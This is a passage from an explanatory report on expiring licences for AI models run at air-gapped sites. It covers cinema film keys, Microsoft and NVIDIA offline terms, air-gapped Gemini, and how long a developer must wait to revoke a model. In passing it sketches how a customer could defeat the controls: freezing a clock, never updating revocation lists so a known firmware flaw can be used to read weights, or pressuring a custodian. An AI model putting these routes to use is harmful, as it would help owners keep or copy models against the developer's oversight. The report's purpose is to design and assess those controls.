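An AI developer would want a clock like the cinema's, but the clock is only one reason cinemas rarely cheat. There are about 150,000 screens worldwide, according to Cinepedia, which is few enough for the studios to run a closed system in which they trust a handful of equipment manufacturers and don't need to trust the cinemas. The media block also hides marks in the picture and sound during playback, which can help a studio trace a pirated copy to the place that showed it. A cinema that cheated would also risk being caught and losing its supply of future films, in return for a few more screenings of a film that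 most of its audience had already seen.

A cinema also gets new keys with every new film, so staff soon discover a faulty clock when a film won't start. With a 90-day lease, a faulty clock could go unnoticed for three months.

A customer whose model lease is ending may have more to gain from defeating the expiry, and less to lose, than a cinema or someone renting a video. There may be no next model, and one key unlocks the whole of the current one, which could stay useful for years. The record of cinemas and video rental doesn't show how well a sealed clock would resist tampering by such a customer.

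Cinema hardware also protects a film better than an AI server would protect a model, even if the server had a separate clock with a battery. A cinema's media block decrypts the film inside the same sealed module that holds its clock, while a model's readable weights sit in GPU memory, outside any such module. Cinema equipment is expensive to certify, however, and in 2026 ISDCF began discussing whether ordinary processors with secure enclaves could replace some of it. If they did, the studios would rely on protections much like those of an AI server and would still need a separate clock with a battery.

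## Why do air-gapped sites get long leases, and what does that cost?

An air-gapped site may have to send someone out with a storage device to fetch each lease renewal, whereas a cinema can receive its next film key by email. If the trip is monthly and sometimes missed, the lease has to last about three months. Companies that sell software to disconnected customers allow longer terms, such as one year at Microsoft and three at NVIDIA. A developer that wants to withdraw its model has to wait until the lease expires.

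### A renewal by courier

The renewal exchange described earlier takes two round trips, because the machine needs the issuer's nonce before it can send its attestation report. The issuer can save a courier one of them by enclosing the nonce for the next request with each license. A renewal might then go as follows, with dates invented for the example:

1. **Request out (day 0).** The software in the TEE picks its own nonce and writes a request that also contains a new attestation report. The report includes the nonce that came with the last license. An operator copies the request to a removable disk.
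2. **Security review (day 2).** A security officer inspects the file and lets the disk leave.
3. **Signing (day 5).** The courier reaches a connected computer and sends the request. The issuer checks the report, confirms that the developer still wants this customer to have the model, and signs a license containing the machine's nonce.
4. **License in (day 8).** Staff scan the returning disk for malware and bring the license in through the site's controlled transfer.
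5. **Installation (day 10).** The software checks the signature and the nonce, then moves its deadline.

The file in step two is small but awkward to review because, as with chip licenses, an officer can't tell random numbers from encrypted secrets. A fixed format and a strict size limit keep any leak small. The attestation report also shows which firmware the site runs, and therefore which known flaws it has not yet fixed. The machine could encrypt the report so that only the issuer can read it, but then the officer couldn't review it.

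Sending the issuer's nonce a month early weakens the evidence, because the owner can produce the report on any day after the nonce arrives. The issuer learns only that the machine was in an approved state at some point since then.

### Two missed trips

Suppose the courier leaves every 30 days and the customer wants the model to keep running through two missed trips in a row. A 90-day lease with no grace period does this. By the earlier formulas, the outage tolerance is 90 − 30 = 60 days and the revocation delay is 90 days. If a license starts on day 0 and the trips on days 30 and 60 are missed, the next license has to arrive by day 90.

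Those formulas assume that messages arrive instantly. If each round trip takes ten days and the software counts the lease from the request, a 90-day license has 80 days left when staff install it. After two missed trips, the courier who leaves on day 90 returns on day 100, when the model has been off for ten days. Avoiding that gap takes a 100-day license. The issuer signs it on day 5, so a developer that changes its mind just afterwards waits 95 days for it to expire.

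A ship that will be out of contact for four months needs a lease longer than that when it sails, so the developer may have to wait that long for the lease to expire.

### Microsoft's and NVIDIA's offline terms

Microsoft sells *disconnected containers*, packages of AI software that run without an internet connection. They recognise and produce speech, translate, analyse language, and read text from images and documents. The license file works as a key that decrypts some of the files in the package, so this product closely resembles the expiring key. A new version may contain newly encrypted files that an old license cannot decrypt, so Microsoft advises customers to download a new license with each update.

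The ordinary version of the same software has to stay in contact with Microsoft's cloud so that Microsoft can measure and bill for its use. Only approved customers can buy the disconnected version. Microsoft expects them to be strategic customers or partners with a reason to be offline, such as no internet connection, only an occasional one, or rules against sending any data back to the cloud.

According to Microsoft, a trial license costs one month's share of the yearly price, and the customer can renew it twice, for three months in total. After that, the customer pays for a year in advance. To get a new license file, someone must run the software on a connected machine, supplying a download setting, an account key and the address of Microsoft's billing service.

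Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, asked for help on behalf of a customer who was testing offline speech recognition. The software had warned that the license would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the license file contains an expiry date after which the software won't run, and said the customer could buy an annual license or move the trial to a connected environment. An air-gapped site can't use the second option, and three days' warning is too short for the ten-day courier trip in the example.

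The containers run on ordinary Linux servers, and Microsoft's instructions don't require a trusted execution environment (TEE). The expiry date therefore works mainly on customers who intend to comply, because an administrator who controls the memory and the clock would have a good chance of defeating it.

NVIDIA's offline licenses cover software that lets virtual machines share a GPU, not model weights. A customer with a disconnected site runs a license server there. An administrator downloads a license file from NVIDIA's website and uploads it to the server by hand. Since version 3.4 of the licensing system, these files have expired three years after download, a change NVIDIA calls a security policy enhancement.

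Machines on the site then borrow licenses from the server for much shorter periods. NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, in an edition with examples from November 2022, gives a default of one day, which customers can set anywhere from ten minutes to seven days. A machine that cannot get a license still runs, starting at full performance, but it slows down after 20 minutes and faces further restrictions after 24 hours.

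Neither company has much to lose from a long lease. Microsoft has already collected the year's payment, and NVIDIA risks only some unpaid use of its software. A one-year lease may be sensible for speech recognition, but that isn't evidence that it would be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Gemini without a connection

Google's Gemini models are a closer comparison because they are general-purpose models that a developer might have safety reasons to withdraw. Early customers for on-site Gemini included three government agencies in Singapore and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google added a search tool that lets defence and intelligence users question their own text, audio and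 video with Gemini inside an air-gapped system.

Google sells two versions of the platform, which Sambi (2026) describes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, and the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware with software that Google manages.

The connected version, which runs Gemini inside protected virtual machines, has a very short lease. It exchanges a heartbeat with Google, and if the heartbeat fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes, according to Google Cloud. Google can therefore withdraw the model in about half an hour, but an honest customer whose internet connection fails loses it just as quickly. Google Cloud allows 12 hours without contact for GKE Enterprise, which manages ordinary software.

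Google has published no comparable limit for the air-gapped version, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* advertises as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require a customer whose subscription ends to stop using Google's models and delete them from every system. Google may also suspend or terminate use immediately if the customer breaks the security rules. The terms mention no expiry date in the software and no renewal message, so as written they rely on the customer to stop using the models and delete them.

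However, the same terms give Google another control, because it offers its generative models on this platform only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", in which customers send requests through an interface and may not download any part of the model. If Google's staff or contractors run the system, they could presumably switch the model off, as long as the customer gives them access to the site.

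Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers a third arrangement. It announced that customers could run Gemini either connected or fully air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the product in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) as a single Dell server with eight GPUs, owned by Cirrascale or the customer. The model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down, records the violation and must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

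Driggers was describing the server's response to tampering when he said it "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong", and he mentioned no expiry date. The server has to reconnect to Google to load a new version of Gemini, which it can do over a private line. If the customer never permits a connection, Cirrascale wipes the old server and replaces it with one that has the new version. A customer who is content with the old version has no documented reason to reconnect the server or have it replaced.

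The published evidence shows no upper limit on the revocation delay for air-gapped Gemini. But the public accounts leave two gaps, and an undisclosed lease could exist in either. Cirrascale's server closely resembles the one Google specifies for its connected version. Both are Dell machines with eight NVIDIA GPUs and protected virtual machines. Under the connected version's heartbeat rule, Cirrascale's server would stop half an hour after disconnection, so the air-gapped version must follow a different rule, which the companies have not described.

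The other gap is what happens after a power cut. If the model really exists only in memory, the server must reload it. With an encrypted copy on its own disks, the server could restart without outside help. If the server needs a connection or has to be replaced, every power failure gives Google a chance to refuse to restore the model.

### The average wait

On average, the developer waits less than the longest possible delay. If the need to revoke is equally likely to arise at any moment, and the customer renews only when the old license runs out, the time left on the license is equally likely to be anything from zero to its full length *L*. The average wait is therefore *L*/2.

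A customer who renews early always has more time left on the lease. If the customer renews an *L*-day lease every *R* days, the remaining time varies between *L* − *R* and *L* days and averages *L* − *R*/2. In the courier example, ignoring travel time, the average is 90 − 15 = 75 days.

| License | Length | Renewed every | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA client, default | 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
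| Microsoft trial | 1 month | 1 month | 15 days | 1 month |
| Courier example | 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| Microsoft annual plan | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| NVIDIA on-site server | 3 years | 3 years | 18 months | 3 years |

If a developer with many customers refused all renewals, its model would go out of use gradually. With 36 sites on three-year licenses and evenly spaced end dates, one site would stop each month, and six would still be running the model after two and a half years.

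The average also depends on the customer not expecting a dispute. A customer who expects one can fetch a new license first, which leaves the developer waiting for almost the whole term. NVIDIA's three-year term starts at download, so a customer who downloaded a new file every year would always have at least two years left. An issuer can limit this by refusing early renewals or by giving every license the same fixed end date, though the customer then has less protection if a courier is late.

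### A license server on the site

An on-site license server seems to allow short leases without a courier. NVIDIA's machines renew daily over the local network. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* gives a default of 21 days for a similar server and a permitted range of 7 to 54 days.

Short local leases help against theft, because a machine carried out of the building cannot reach the license server and its lease soon ends. They also let staff move licenses from a broken machine to a working one. But they don't protect against the site's owner, because the server will keep renewing leases as long as its own license is valid. That license has to be brought in across the air gap.

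The developer's wait is therefore the length of the server's license plus the last lease the server grants. Under NVIDIA's terms, this could reach three years and one day. Cutting the local lease from seven days to ten minutes would shorten the total by less than 1%.

An on-site key manager has the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of its architecture that uses two products from Fortanix, a security company. One checks attestation reports, and the other stores the model's keys and releases them to machines that pass. Both can run on the customer's premises. The model provider controls the rule for releasing the keys, but the customer controls the infrastructure.

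Over a network, the provider could change that rule and the next request for a key would fail. At an air-gapped site, somebody has to carry the change inside, and an owner who wants to keep the model can refuse it, just as he could block an off command. The key manager's own authority therefore has to expire unless the provider renews it. That requires a trusted clock and a record that the owner can't roll back, so the same problem now applies to another machine on the owner's premises.

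This arrangement benefits the customer more than the developer. A model server that needs permission at every start can get it in seconds from an on-site key manager instead of waiting for a courier. But the key manager becomes a single point of failure, so the site should have a spare. NVIDIA lets customers link up to nine license servers so that another takes over when one fails.

### Old attestation data

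A connected key manager can look up the current reference values and revoked certificates each time it checks an attestation report. NVIDIA tells air-gapped sites to store the GPU reference data in advance but doesn't give a maximum age for it.

Suppose a site stores the reference values and the revocation list on 1 January, and on 10 January the manufacturer finds a flaw that lets an owner read protected memory. The manufacturer revokes the certificate for the affected firmware, but the site's key manager still has the old list and keeps releasing keys to machines with the flaw. If the monthly courier misses two trips, this could continue for about three months. An owner who wants to read the weights has a strong incentive never to update the list.

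This can do more damage than a long lease, because a customer who copies the weights through a known flaw keeps them permanently. The stored data should therefore expire no later than the key manager's license. The simplest way is to deliver a new list with every license and have the key manager refuse either one if it arrives without the other.

Old reference values can also shut out a careful customer. If a hospital installs the corrected firmware before the new reference values arrive, its machine's fingerprint won't match the old ones, and the key manager will withhold the key even though the machine is now safer. Whoever delivers a firmware update to an isolated site should bring the matching reference values on the same disk.

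### What the customer wants from a long lease

A long lease protects the customer against events unrelated to the developer. Bad weather can ground the courier, an epidemic can close the site to visitors, or the one person with clearance to carry disks can leave the job. Each would stop a model on a short lease, possibly during an emergency, when staff most need it. A customer may also fear the developer itself, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and want enough time to replace a model that the developer withdraws.

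Some customers object to sending a renewal request as much as to the key's expiry. Driggers told VentureBeat that banks have "regulatory issues where they can't have something out of their control" and insist on an air gap. Microsoft sells its disconnected containers partly for organisations that may not send any data to the cloud, and such an organisation might have to treat even a nonce as forbidden. Replacing the server avoids the outgoing message, but the old server has to leave the building, and a site that guards its disks closely may not accept an assurance that the contractor has wiped it.

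A very long lease is also a risk for the customer, because a three-year license can run out after everyone who installed it has moved to other jobs. Cinemas nearly had this problem with their forgotten certificates. Staff who renew every month know the procedure and notice quickly when it fails, so a customer could reduce the risk by renewing monthly even on a long license. This would also give the developer newer attestation reports, but it would not shorten the developer's wait for the lease to expire, since each renewal would restart the long term.

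### Sending renewals one way

If the customer objects mainly to data leaving the site, the developer can send renewals that need no request. It could broadcast signed licenses by satellite or radio, or pass them through a *data diode*, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. If the customer blocks the signal, the lease runs out.

Frequent delivery removes most of the gap between the outage a site can tolerate and the developer's wait. With a monthly courier, tolerating a 60-day outage meant a 90-day wait. With a daily broadcast, a 61-day license gives the same tolerance and a 61-day wait. The customer might also accept a shorter license, because a rooftop receiver probably fails less often than a courier. With a 14-day license, the site could tolerate 13 days without a signal.

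A broadcast license cannot contain a nonce from the machine, so it must state a calendar end date, as a film key does. The site needs a sealed clock like a cinema's, since an owner who could set the clock back could reuse an old broadcast. The issuer also receives no attestation reports. It could ask for one by courier once a year and stop the broadcasts if none arrives, but a machine with a newly discovered flaw might go unnoticed for most of that year.

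The site may also refuse to install a receiver, because any incoming channel could let in malware. But a signed license can fit into a few hundred bytes, so staff could bring it in and scan it as a barcode printed on paper, which is much easier to inspect than a disk.

Some isolated sites already receive regular software deliveries. Google's terms require air-gapped customers who operate the platform themselves to install each new release within 30 days of being notified. A license could come with the same delivery, so the developer would need no extra trips. A customer who skipped the license would probably be missing security fixes too.

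### Licenses stored in advance

A developer could deliver 13 one-week licenses at once instead of a single 91-day license. But if the customer holds all of them, the developer must still wait just as long for the customer's access to expire, as with heartbeats generated in advance.

The developer could leave the licenses with a third party, such as a local law firm, that hands over one each Monday and stops when the developer calls. The revocation delay would then be about a week. The site would depend on a trip across town instead of a courier reaching the developer. The licenses would need start dates as well as end dates, so that a customer who obtained the whole set could not use them early on several machines.

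### A resident custodian

A *resident custodian* would be a person at or near the site who issues the renewals and works for the developer or for a third party that both sides trust. The custodian could carry a small signing device and approve a one-day license each morning. To withdraw the model, the developer would tell the custodian to stop issuing renewals, and the model would shut down within a day of the message arriving.

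The arrangement works only if the developer can reach the custodian without the owner's help, for example by phoning them at home in the evening. A custodian aboard a submarine is as isolated as the machine and will keep signing licenses because no instruction to stop can arrive. If the custodian had to stop unless the developer confirmed each week, the site could again tolerate only short outages, which is the problem the arrangement was meant to avoid.

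An owner might also seize the signing device or pressure its custodian, so the device's own authority should expire, perhaps after 90 days, with the custodian renewing it on trips away from the site. Revocation could still take about 90 days in the worst case. If the owner argues and stalls but doesn't use force, which is more common, it takes a day or two, much less than with an annual license.

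The site has to pay for this and needs a second custodian to cover illness and holidays. A military customer may refuse to give a supplier's employee the power to stop its systems. Google's operated service suggests that some air-gapped customers accept outside operators, though it is easier to sell customers an operator than a custodian who guards the system against them.

### Limiting the work instead of the wait

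If none of these methods is acceptable, the developer can keep the long lease and add a work limit, such as the hospital's limit of 270 million tokens for 90 days, described earlier.

The developer could also make the allowance shrink as the license ages. Suppose the software permits 90 million tokens in the first 30 days, which covers the hospital's normal use, then 45 million in the next 30 and 22.5 million in the last 30. As long as the courier arrives every month, the hospital notices no restriction. After two missed trips, it still has a working model, at a quarter of its usual capacity. An owner whom the developer has cut off gets at most 157.5 million tokens, 42% less than if the allowance had stayed at 90 million every 30 days. If he freezes the clock, he gets only the first 90 million, because the later allowances never become available.

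NVIDIA's licensed GPU software already uses this kind of gradual limit, slowing down in stages when it can't get a license. The reduction suits routine work better than emergencies. If a flood closed the roads for two months, the hospital might have more patients than usual but only a quarter of its normal allowance.
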